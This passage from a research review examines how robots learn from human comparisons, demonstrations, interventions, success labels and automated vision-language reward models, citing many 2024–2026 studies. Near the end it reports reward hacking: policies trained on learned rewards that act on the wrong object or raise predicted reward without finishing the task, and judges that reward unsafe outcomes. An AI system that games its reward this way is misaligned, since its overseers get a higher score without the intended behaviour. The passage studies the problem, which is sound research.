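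In simulation, stronger steering reduced success rates by 20% to 30%, and on one task the success rate fell to about 30%. The robot's initial attempts at that task had a spread of only about 1%, which gave the user little to choose from. Rho and colleagues followed this up with two policies that both started from demonstrations of carrying a bowl at about 15 centimetres. When the demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres, the method reached about 24 centimetres with more than 85% success. When they ranged from 14 to 16 centimetres, it reached only about 20, and roughly half the attempts succeeded.

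Personal preferences can also be easier to demonstrate than to express through comparisons. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, taught real arms to fold clothes in particular styles. They used 60 demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of an unwanted one. Across nine combinations of garment and style, their method earned 69% of the available points on average, compared with 56% for ordinary imitation of the wanted style. The study did not use comparisons, and someone had to operate the arms to express each preference.

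### New behaviour, better quality and personal fit

There are 13 results from comparisons or rankings on physical machines, counting each behaviour or device once. This excludes *MAPL* and the nut-on-peg task, which were simulated, and the clothes-folding arms, which learned from demonstrations.

| What the machine gained | Results | Count |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | Drone's vertical figure-eight; arm's high carry and throw | 3 |
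| Better quality | Setting a table, serving toast, folding shorts, putting a cube into a chosen bowl, placing a cube faster | 5 |
| Personal fit | Atalante, ankle and hip exoskeletons; movement styles for a four-legged robot | 4 |
| No gain over a hand-written reward | Drone's powerloop | 1 |

None of the three new behaviours comes from a task that engineers had tried and failed to write a reward for and operators had tried and failed to demonstrate. The figure-eight comes closest, because a person judged it and nobody had written a formula for it. The five quality results come from only two research groups, both in 2026, and four of them come from a method that collects more than the standard overall preference.

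Human judgment was hardest to replace in the exoskeleton studies, where the machines learned the least. The drone and the arms learned much more, but mostly to meet goals that an engineer could have measured or an operator could have demonstrated. An exoskeleton that learned its entire gait from its wearer's comfort would be a much stronger test, but someone would have to wear it before it could walk without falling.

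## Comparisons against other kinds of human input

Most robots recently taught to do difficult physical work learned from demonstrations, operators taking over the controls, and people's judgments of whether an attempt had worked, without any comparisons. These inputs also count as human feedback, so it is easy to credit comparisons with progress that they produced.

### Success labels and a clock

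The espresso robot is the most important example. Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence call its model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ and the training method RECAP. They began with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each new task, they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations until it was good enough to be worth running on its own. They then ran one or more rounds of further training. In each round, the robot attempted the task hundreds of times, people labelled the attempts and sometimes took control, and the researchers retrained the policy on all the data.

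The positive or negative advantage label on each action comes from the value network, which predicts how many steps remain until success. If $D_t$ is its prediction at step $t$, then the advantage of the next $N$ steps is, apart from a rescaling,

$$A_t = D_t - D_{t+N} - N.$$

Suppose the network predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The prediction has fallen by 100 in 50 steps, so the advantage is +50, which is one second at 50 commands per second. If the robot fumbles the cup and the prediction falls only to 980 in those 50 steps, the advantage is −30.

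A success label does not identify which movement ruined the shot. A 200-second espresso attempt contains 10,000 steps and gets one human verdict. The value network, trained on many attempts, can estimate where each one went wrong. This largely solves the problem without anyone labeling individual steps by hand, though the estimates may be mistaken.

The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and, in another run, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but a comparison with the same model fine-tuned only on selected demonstrations is better evidence of learning. On espresso and a varied laundry task, the final policy had more than twice as many successful completions per hour as that model and about half as many failures. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

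For T-shirts, the researchers used no interventions. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, the robot folded about 50% more shirts per hour, and its success rate had passed 90% after the first round. In a stricter test, the collar had to end up centred and facing upwards, and each shirt started in a position from which the original policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without interventions, raised success to 97%. Practice and success labels can be enough to improve a robot that has already learned from demonstrations.

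Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "not fully autonomous", because people still label attempts, intervene and reset the scene. Resets may be the largest part of this work. One round of training to assemble cardboard boxes used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions. If each had run to the ten-minute limit used in testing, they would have taken 160 robot-hours, with somebody putting out a new box sheet each time. Asking for comparisons instead of labels would not remove this work, since the robot has to make the attempts either way.

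A success label and a completion time already rank most pairs of attempts, since any success beats any failure and a faster success beats a slower one. A program could generate those comparisons without asking anyone. Human comparisons add information only when people care about more than success and speed, such as how gently the robot handles a cup. They also have an advantage when all or nearly all attempts get the same label. A success label carries one bit of information at a 50% success rate, about 0.19 bits on average at 97%, and none at zero. A comparison between two successful folds or two failed ones can still carry up to one bit.

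Nobody knows whether this theoretical advantage would have mattered for RECAP. Amin and colleagues tested two other ways of training the policy on the same data, and both did worse than RECAP, but neither learned from preferences.

### Taking over the controls

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported even higher success rates with HIL-SERL, a Berkeley system that relied heavily on interventions. An operator first takes about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of a finished task and 1,000 of an unfinished one. A classifier trained on these examples then detects when the robot has succeeded, so nobody has to label each attempt. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, watches the robot practise, and intervenes with a 3D mouse when it goes wrong.

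On twelve tasks, including inserting a memory card, threading a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6. Policies trained to imitate people had an average success rate of 49.7%. On ten of the tasks, these policies received about as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL, so the gap on those tasks comes from how the robot used the human input rather than how much it got.

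The researchers also varied the human input on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time, and never fitted a car dashboard panel. Corrections therefore seem to matter most when the robot has to react to small errors as it moves, and much less for a practised motion like the pan flip.

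Other groups have had trouble reproducing HIL-SERL's success. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the public code to their own arm and tested it on five tasks. Its success rates ranged from 0% to 16.7%, and simply imitating corrections did better on all five. *OHP-RL* reports that HIL-SERL succeeded 98% of the time at pressing a bell, 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag.

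Researchers promoting a new method have less reason to tune a rival's, and some of these training runs were probably too short for HIL-SERL. The operator's habits may also matter. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against long takeovers in which the operator completes the task, because the value network then overestimates the robot's own chances of success. Their 100% success rate probably reflects what a team that knows the system well can achieve.

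The best recent results with interventions come from the *ReF-HIL* system, which reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished between 91.7% and 100%. It learns from successful human attempts which actions are promising, and limits the robot's practice to actions close to the human ones without requiring it to copy them. When Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the human actions on a cable-routing task, success after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%. Each version was trained only once, but the result suggests that human actions are more useful as a starting point than as something to copy exactly.

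### Reading a takeover as a preference

If a correction is not the best possible action, it may still be better than what the robot was about to do. *OHP-RL* builds on this weaker assumption. Whenever a person takes over, the program stores the person's action $a_p$ as preferred and the action $a_w$ that the policy had proposed as rejected. It then adds a term to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective,

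$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_p \rVert - \lVert a - a_w \rVert\big),$$

where $a$ is the action the current policy chooses in situation $s$. Training tries to make the term small, which moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

Suppose the robot was about to keep its gripper still, but the operator moved it 3 centimetres to the right. For this case, the table compares the term in brackets with plain imitation, which uses only the distance to the operator's action.

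| Policy now moves the gripper | Imitation penalty | Preference term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 3 | 3 |
| 1 cm | 2 | 1 |
| 3 cm | 0 | −3 |
| 5 cm | 2 | −3 |

Imitation penalises a move of 5 centimetres as much as a move of 1. The preference term is the same at 3 and at 5, so the task reward can determine which is better. But the preference term would be just as low at 50 centimetres, so it is a poor guide by itself. On the bell task, the robot succeeded every time with both parts of the objective but only 34% of the time without the reinforcement learning part.

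The factor $\beta(s)$, a learned number between 0 and 1, controls how much the preference counts. It rises when the person's action looks better than the policy's current choice and falls when the policy has become better than the person. Training pushes it towards zero in situations where nobody intervened.

Using the preference method, the robot succeeded 100% of the time with the bell, 70% with the ball and 68% with the sandbag. The best competing method, which partly imitates corrections, reached 100%, 46% and 66%. The gap on the sandbag widened when operators only moved the arm somewhere safe instead of towards the goal. The competing method fell from 66% to 30%, while the preference method fell from 68% to 52%. Moving the arm to safety is a poor demonstration of how to move a sandbag, but it may still be better than what the robot was doing.

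Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, dispensed with pairs. They argue that a robot can't usually return to exactly the same situation to try a second action, so real pairs are hard to collect. Their method, HAPO, marks single actions instead. The ten actions before a takeover count as undesirable, and the person's actions and the rest of the robot's count as desirable. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, training raises

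$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z) & \text{if the action is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z - r) & \text{if it is undesirable,} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy from before the round began, and $z$ measures how far apart the two policies are overall. If $z$ is 0, doubling the probability of a desirable action raises $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.67, and so does halving the probability of an undesirable one. Plain imitation has no equivalent of the second line, so it can copy or ignore an action but can't learn to avoid it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ concentrate training on desirable actions the policy still gets wrong and undesirable ones it still comes close to.

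On four simulated tasks, HAPO averaged 48% success, compared with 40.5% for the policy it started from and 39% for imitating the corrections. A real arm was then tested on fitting a square piece onto a peg, with 20 attempts under normal conditions and 20 under each of three changes to the scene. Out of 80 attempts per method, it succeeded in 45 with HAPO, 22 with imitation, and 36 with a method that built preference pairs from the same takeovers. Chance could explain the difference between 45 and 36.

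In simulation, Xia and colleagues also trained a policy on pairs whose rejected actions were made by adding random noise to the policy's own actions. This policy averaged 37%, slightly worse than the starting policy. The robot seems to have benefited from learning about its real mistakes, whether or not they came in pairs.

A takeover may not identify those mistakes accurately. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated arms on three tasks. When people took over, the robot's current action was about as good as its actions at other times, but progress had stalled over the preceding stretch. The action that *OHP-RL* stores as rejected may therefore have done little harm. HAPO's window of ten actions is more likely to include the real mistake, but it will also count some good actions as mistakes. The human corrections in *Q-OIL* were also often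 worse than what the trained policy would later do in the same situation.

Teegavarapu and colleagues drew a different conclusion from these habits. Their method avoids trusting corrections too much without treating them as preferences. It gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during takeovers, so that it explores what the person tried, and the bonus loses influence as takeovers become rarer. When four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, this worked better than imitating corrections or using HIL-SERL's approach. On real two-armed robots, it put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never did.

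The timing of takeovers contains usable information about preferences. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned 876 corrections from 120 people into preference pairs by assuming that a robot's behaviour gets steadily worse before a takeover. A model trained on these pairs predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. The study did not train a robot on the result. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) does train policies on preferences extended to predicted future situations, but only in simulation and on the assumption that the expert always knows the best correction.

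In these methods, people steer the robot and a program records the preference, so nobody has to compare two clips. "Learning from comparisons" deserves some credit for these results if it means using a training objective with a better and a worse option, but not if it means asking a person which clip is better.

### Rewards written as code

Comparisons have made the least progress in walking. Legged robots usually learn to walk in simulation from a reward written as code, with terms for following the commanded speed, staying level and avoiding jerky movements. The simulator computes all of these quantities exactly, so a program can score billions of steps without human attention. Comparisons therefore have to improve on a formula that already works. Because such formulas exist, *MAPL* could measure its simulated four-legged robot against an expert's reward.

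Language models now do much of the work of writing reward formulas. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. After several rounds of drafting and revision, its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This spared people the work of shaping a reward, but they still had to define success in code so that the system could select the best rewards.

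Its successors depend less on a fixed simulation and a preset measure of success. *DrEureka* (2024) also had the language model choose how to vary the simulated physics, and a controller trained this way kept a real four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball. In *REvolve* (2024), Hazra and colleagues used human feedback on the trained behaviour to decide which reward programs to keep. This approach is attractive for driving or natural-looking walking, because people judge the behaviour and engineers can still read the resulting program.

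Hand-written rewards work less well for tasks that involve handling objects. Luo, Xu and colleagues considered shaped rewards slow to design and, for some complex tasks, infeasible, so they trained a success classifier instead. A simulator always provides a robot's walking speed, but a motherboard provides no measurement of how well a memory card is lining up with its slot.

A formula can also miss what people want even when every quantity in it is known. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true score shown above it to help with close calls. Seeing the scores encouraged them to agree with the formula, but in some pairs most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. These pairs illustrate the problem but don't show how often it occurs.

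### Tests of one input against another

A fair test would give each kind of input the same amount of human time. OpenAI's backflip experiment comes closest in the early literature. Comparisons took about half as long as writing a reward function, but the researchers were judging their own method.

Two years later, *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) used another method to teach the same simulated robot to flip. A person watched a third of a second of the robot next to the matching part of a demonstration video and rated how similar the two were from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict the ratings, and its output served as the reward. The researchers tested 350 of these ratings against 350 comparisons and against a hand-written reward.

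| Human input | Backflips in 8 seconds | Score on the hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 2 | 19,860 |
| One video and 350 similarity ratings | 2 | 3,365 |
| 350 comparisons | 1 | 2,064 |

Comparisons came last, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The video showed a robot that had already learned to flip from the hand-written reward, which was also used for scoring. The raters were therefore matching the robot to a recording of high-scoring behaviour, which nobody would have for an unsolved task. More than half of the comparisons involved random movements, whereas Christiano and colleagues had drawn only a quarter from an untrained policy. With PEBBLE, a robot later learned the flip from 50 comparisons, so a rerun with current methods could easily reverse the ranking.

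Gandhi and colleagues also trained the Hopper to flip using a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip and 365 ratings. This is a more realistic use of the method because such videos are easy to find, but the researchers did not test comparisons against this approach.

The study matched the number of labels but not the time people spent giving them, and some kinds of input can take much longer than others. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed signals for a robot. Responding to a query took them 27 seconds on average, while picking out an appealing behaviour to try on the robot took 9. A test with equal numbers of each would therefore give queries three times as much human time. Comparing the very short clips used in 2017 took three to five seconds.

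Most other tests either keep the human input fixed and vary the algorithm, as HIL-SERL's did, or add one kind of input to another. Preference comparisons have fairly clearly outperformed at least one alternative, a language model's reward, at capturing movement styles for a four-legged robot.

### Where comparisons are worth asking for

Comparisons work best when the goal depends on someone's experience or taste. An exoskeleton wearer, for example, can say which of two gaits is more comfortable but can't demonstrate the right one while the machine is moving their legs. Similarly, a company could ask thousands of customers which of two folded shirts looks better. Comparisons are also useful when many attempts succeed but some are careless. Freeform Preference Learning's results on setting a table suggest that the gain in such cases can be large if people judge separate qualities.

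For tasks with a clear ending, success labels are a more efficient use of human effort than comparisons, because a person has to watch two attempts to make one comparison, and completion time supplies much of the detail that a success label leaves out. Interventions work better than comparisons when the robot keeps getting stuck and an operator knows the way out, since a takeover demonstrates a recovery, while a comparison only indicates that getting stuck was worse. In simulated walking, written rewards are preferable to comparisons because applying them takes no further human effort once someone has written them.

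On this evidence, comparisons account for a small part of what robot arms have recently learned. HIL-SERL and RECAP did not use them, and the methods that treat takeovers as preferences got their data from people steering the robot. Comparisons have contributed more to tuning exoskeletons.

An experiment is still needed to test RECAP's success labels against comparisons of named qualities. Both methods should start from the same pretrained model and use the same number of human hours, including time spent watching, resetting and steering. The tasks should reward care as well as completion, and people outside the project should judge the results. The experiment would need more trials than robotics papers usually run, because distinguishing a 75% success rate from an 85% one takes about 250 attempts per method by the usual statistical standards. Several of the results above rest on 20 or 30.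 Until someone runs this experiment, there is little direct evidence on whether comparisons are a better use of a person's time than success labels.

| Input | Skill the person needs | Main human cost | Information gained | Best current result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Operating the robot well enough to do the task | 20 to 30 recordings for HIL-SERL; 100 or more for many imitation policies | A complete way of doing the task, including the person's flaws | Jenga block removed in 100 of 100 trials, from 30 demonstrations and practice with a success signal |
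| Intervention | Operating the robot, and noticing trouble in time | An operator watching throughout training, often for an hour or more | When the robot got stuck, and one way to recover | 91.7% to 100% on five tasks (Luo, Wang and colleagues) |
| Success label | Recognising a finished task | A moment per attempt, plus resets over hundreds of attempts | At most one bit per attempt; none while every attempt fails | 97% on strict T-shirt folding without interventions (Amin and colleagues) |
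| Comparison | Telling better from worse | 3 to 5 seconds for short simulated clips; longer for whole attempts | At most one bit per two-way choice, even between two failures; more with several named qualities | 75% on four real-arm tasks (Torne and colleagues); hip exoskeleton settings from 12 answers (Ramella and colleagues) |
| Written reward | Programming, or describing the task and a measure of success to a language model | Hours of design and tuning, then nothing per attempt | A score for every step, limited to what the program can measure | A real four-legged robot balancing on a yoga ball (*DrEureka*) |

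## Reward models that replace the human judge

Demonstrations, takeovers, success labels and comparisons all take a person's time on every new task. Since 2024, researchers have tried to have vision-language models, large networks that answer questions about images and text, do the judging instead. This work still uses comparisons to train networks, though often no person made them. If it succeeds, robots could practise without waiting for a rater, which would strengthen the claim that feedback extends what they can learn. But the safety case for feedback depended on the reward coming from what people want, and a reward that no person gave may measure something else.

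### Asking a model which picture is better

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) kept PEBBLE's training loop but replaced the human judge with Gemini or GPT-4V. The program sent the vision-language model two camera images and a one-line goal, such as bringing a cube as close as possible to a hole. The model described how well each image met the goal, then judged whether the first was better, the second was better, or there was no difference. The program dropped the pairs with no difference and fitted a reward model to the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating each image as a one-frame clip.

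Comparisons worked better than scores, as they had with people in 2017. When the researchers asked for a score between 0 and 1 for each image, the robots did worse on all seven simulated tasks. On the drawer-opening task, most scores were zero, so the reward model probably learned to predict zero for everything.

On every task except folding a cloth, robots trained on the model's comparisons did at least as well as robots trained on comparisons computed from the benchmark's own reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because that reward included a bonus for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require. As in most earlier benchmarks, though, all seven tasks had known rewards. On three of them, Wang, Sun and colleagues also made the robot arm transparent in the images to focus the model on the object, a change that is easy to make only in simulation.

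Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, showed Gemini three frames from each clip and trained the policy directly on its answers, using the contrastive method of Hejna and colleagues. About 20% to 30% of the answers were wrong, but the robots still averaged 70% success on four simulated tasks, compared with 78% when every answer was correct and 52% when the policy imitated all the recordings. Collecting 10,000 answers took around ten hours. The contractors of 2017, at three to five seconds per answer, would have needed 8 to 14 hours, so using Gemini saved human labor but hardly any time.

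### Training one judge for many robots

Both methods need thousands of fresh answers for each new task. A general-purpose reward model avoids this because its developers train it once, on recordings of many robots, and it then scores video of a new task from the written instruction alone. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings that cover 21 types of robot and include videos of people working with their hands.

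They started from an open vision-language model with four billion parameters and gave it three outputs. Each output has its own loss, and training minimises the sum:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}.$$

The progress output estimates how much of the task is done. In a successful recording with $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. If the program samples eight frames, the fourth gets 0.5 and the last gets 1, and nobody checks whether the task was half done by the fourth frame. The success output learns to give 1 for the last frame and 0 for all the others.

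These targets don't work for a failed attempt. A robot might carry a cup most of the way, drop it, and spend the rest of the recording groping for it, so a person would have to decide how much progress each frame showed. But a program can safely assume that the attempt was worse than a successful one. The preference output relies on this assumption. It takes two videos and an instruction and gives the probability that the robot follows the instruction better in the first video. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as Christiano and colleagues.

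A program makes the pairs in three ways, without asking anyone to compare them:

| Source of the pair | Preferred video | Rejected video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | A success, or the attempt with more recorded progress | A failure, or a less complete attempt at the same task |
| Mismatched instructions | The video that belongs to the instruction | A video of some other task |
| Reversed video | Part of a success, played forwards | The same part played backwards, or forwards and then partly backwards |

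Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the network can't use length as a clue to quality.

The 2017 algorithm learned its reward directly from comparisons. Robometer has separate preference and progress outputs, and robots train on the progress output. Comparisons can affect that reward only by changing the parts of the network that the outputs share, so it was not obvious that they would help much.

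Adding comparisons and failed attempts made the model much better at ranking attempts. Liang and colleagues tested whether it could put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order, using 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. The model scored 0.31 without comparisons, 0.54 with them, and 0.64 when failed attempts were also added (the paper's text gives 0.66). The best rival scored 0.50. Ignoring ties, the model's three scores correspond to ordering about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly.

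A pretrained policy controlling a real robot arm put a bowl on a table in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with rewards from Robometer, it succeeded in 85%. With RoboReward it reached only 55%, because that model often assigned the maximum reward when the arm had picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each success rate was measured over 20 trials.

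Another group measured much smaller gains. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot with several judges under the same conditions. Its success rate started at 55.6% and rose to 57.4% with Robometer, 58.9% with their own progress model and 60.7% with the simulator's true reward. With RoboReward it fell to 53.4%. They trained one policy per judge, and results varied by one to three points between evaluations, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. Even the true reward added only five points, so there was little room for any judge to produce a large gain. Still, each of the three teams found its own model the best, so results from outside groups deserve extra weight.

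Wu and colleagues also trained a separate model to compare the current camera image with an earlier one. As a live reward, it did slightly worse than the progress model and took about seven seconds per answer instead of 0.4. Comparisons seem more useful for training a judge than as the judge's output.

### RoboReward against a human judge

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, trained a reward model on 45,072 scored examples instead of comparisons. The model scores a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Some of the examples came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several laboratories run robots and score the results. The rest came from a large public collection of demonstrations, nearly all successful.

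The researchers created failure examples from successful videos by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction is to do that, a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. They used language models to write the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini to check the scores and remove any that failed the check.

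The benchmark has 2,831 further examples, each checked by a person. RoboReward's larger version was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, by 0.91. GPT-5 mini's error may be understated, because the model was used to filter the examples and the human checkers saw its reasoning before they accepted or rejected a score.

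Training on invented failures mostly improved the model's scoring of other invented failures. When Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained the smaller version without them, its average error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. But on the RoboArena examples, which show real robot failures scored by people, the error was 0.80 without the invented failures and 0.81 with them. The researchers conclude that the invented failures help the model generalise to other robots and scenes. They may be right, but the examples from those robots were made in the same way as the training data, so the lower error could reflect familiarity with that method rather than better judgment.

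The real-robot experiment is more informative because one of its conditions used a human judge. A robot arm practised two tasks with rewards from a person, from RoboReward or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The person gave a plain success label. The table shows success over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
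| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% | 27.5% |
| RoboReward, larger version | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Person | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |

RoboReward produced about three-quarters as much improvement as the person's labels. Its lead over Gemini is too large to be chance, but with so few trials, the person's lead over RoboReward is only suggestive. Gemini made obvious mistakes. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. In its description of the failed attempt, the gripper closed around the handle and pulled.

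A general-purpose judge can make a robot worse at its task. Wu and colleagues had real robots imitate the attempts that a judge had scored highly. When the judge was an unspecialised Qwen3-VL, the success rate fell from 43% to 32% for stacking a can on a cube and from 47% to 18% for opening a drawer. When the judge was the same model with extra training on robot videos, the rates rose to 55% and 62%.

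### Whether human feedback was the bottleneck

Human judgments did not much limit learning in the real-robot tasks above, though the capability argument for automated judges is that they remove this limit by supplying as many judgments as anyone wants. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained each policy for 6,000 steps, which took at least 86 attempts of at most 70 steps each. At five seconds per label, a person could have judged 86 attempts in about seven minutes. Someone also had to be there to reset the task by closing the drawer or putting the monkey back, and Robometer's training runs needed people for resets too.

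Automated judges matter much more in simulation, where a program does the resetting. Wu and colleagues trained for about 768,000 steps and requested a score every ten steps, for a total of nearly 77,000 scores. A person who spent five seconds on each would have needed more than 100 hours. Real robots could reach such numbers too if a company ran hundreds of them in places where they could reset their own tasks, and automated judges would then remove a real limit.

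If a reward model replaces the human judge, the quality of its judgments matters. Robots trained with RoboReward performed worse than those trained on a person's judgments, despite having the same amount of practice. In simulated tests, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it. More feedback of the same quality would not necessarily close the gap, because inaccurate feedback can reinforce mistakes.

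Users of a general-purpose judge also still have to collect data. On a separate robot-failure collection of about 11,000 recordings, Robometer's rank correlation was 0.44, and it rose to 0.80 only after further training on that collection. Robometer also detected failures less reliably when cloth was involved. On a scale where 1 means catching every failure without a false alarm, it scored 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel. Folding matters more to the capability claim because it is hard to write a reward for.

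A judge that relies on a camera cannot assess some goals, such as an exoskeleton wearer's comfort. Automated judges have mostly learned to recognise tasks like moving objects and opening drawers, where success was already easy to label.

### Completing a task and doing it acceptably

In 2017, a reward model predicted which clip a person would choose, and the person could reject a clip for a reason nobody had written down. In Robometer's training data, the comparisons are still called preferences, but the preferred video is usually the one that shows more of the task completed, or shows the right task, rather than the one a person approved of.

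Robometer's rules never pair two recordings of the same task if both count as complete. If a robot setting a table drops the plates into place in one recording but not in the other, the model gets no signal that one was better. Yet judgments of this kind produced the large gains in Freeform Preference Learning. If the robot knocks over a glass halfway through and carries on, the progress target keeps rising, because it depends only on how much of the recording has passed. RoboArena's scores are a partial exception, since they came from people who may have marked down careless work.

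RoboReward's scoring has a similar gap. Its five levels describe how far the final state meets the instruction. GPT-5 mini is also prompted to ignore objects that the task doesn't need when it checks examples. This makes sense for matching an instruction to a video, but it would also mean ignoring a broken glass that wasn't part of the task.

Tests against human judgments suggest that the worry is justified. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, used RoboArena's human scores to check three earlier reward models, one of which was a prompted GPT-5. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. Including a safety requirement in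 the instruction is therefore not enough to make a reward model enforce it.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy did not test Robometer or RoboReward, which may well do better. Robometer was trained on many real failures, and in one example its progress estimate fell sharply when the robot dropped a marker. The policy trained on its rewards also learned to avoid collisions that the starting policy had often made. But those collisions had interfered with the task, and a robot has no such reason to avoid harm that doesn't affect the task. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train Robometer to recognise safety-critical states. They suggest adding another output for this, trained on safety labels, which somebody would have to provide.

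Better data can make a model's rankings more accurate. When Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 written descriptions of common failures, its rankings hardly improved. Videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the videos came with a score for each moment. The model produced these scores, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with a person's preference. A fairly small amount of human judgment about bad behaviour therefore brought the model's rankings closer to people's.

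One objection is that the problem comes from the camera, which can't measure force or detect the sound of a crack. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these behaviours well without measuring forces either. That is a good answer when a lid visibly hits a bowl, but a weaker one when a grip bruises fruit.

Automation is only partly responsible for these problems. Human success labels also measure completion, and the value network behind Amin and colleagues' espresso robot predicted the time left until success. But a person labelling an attempt can refuse to call it a success after seeing something the definition left out. An automated judge must also stay accurate while a policy trains to raise the score it gives. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training on Robometer's rewards raised drawer-opening success by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object.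 In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

### What people still decide

The people who choose a reward model's training recordings also determine which failures it can learn to recognise. Most public collections leave out failures because researchers gathered the recordings for imitation learning. Liang and colleagues deliberately included failures. They also examined ten recordings from each source to find out when the task ended, because operators often kept recording afterwards. They released the model and its data, so other groups can check these choices.

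People also define success, sometimes in fine detail. Under RoboReward's rules, a robot that puts an object in the right place but loses the cloth that should stay under it has committed a minor fault, and its score drops by one point. Someone chose that penalty, and a restaurant might choose a different one. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same recording, so a user who writes "clear the table" instead of "put the dishes away" may be changing the robot's training without knowing it.

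People still have to check the reward model's judgments. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its reward model too often labeled failed attempts as successes, so the researchers counted a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 80%. When they checked the model against their own labels on 40 attempts, the stricter rule produced far fewer false positives than the original one.

A check of that size can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If 20 of 40 attempts were failures and a judge detected them all, it could still miss up to 14% of failures, at the 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a person would have to watch about 3,000 attempts. An automated judge could flag suspicious attempts for people to watch first, but only if it can already detect the kind of harm they are looking for.

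## Whether learning from comparisons makes machines safer

Human judgments could make machines safer in three ways. A machine might do what its trainer meant instead of exploiting a flaw in its reward. It might injure fewer people and break fewer things. Or experience with robots might help researchers oversee more capable AI systems. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a car that engineers train to drive aggressively may do what they meant but put cyclists in more danger.

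### Mistaken raters and mistaken reward models

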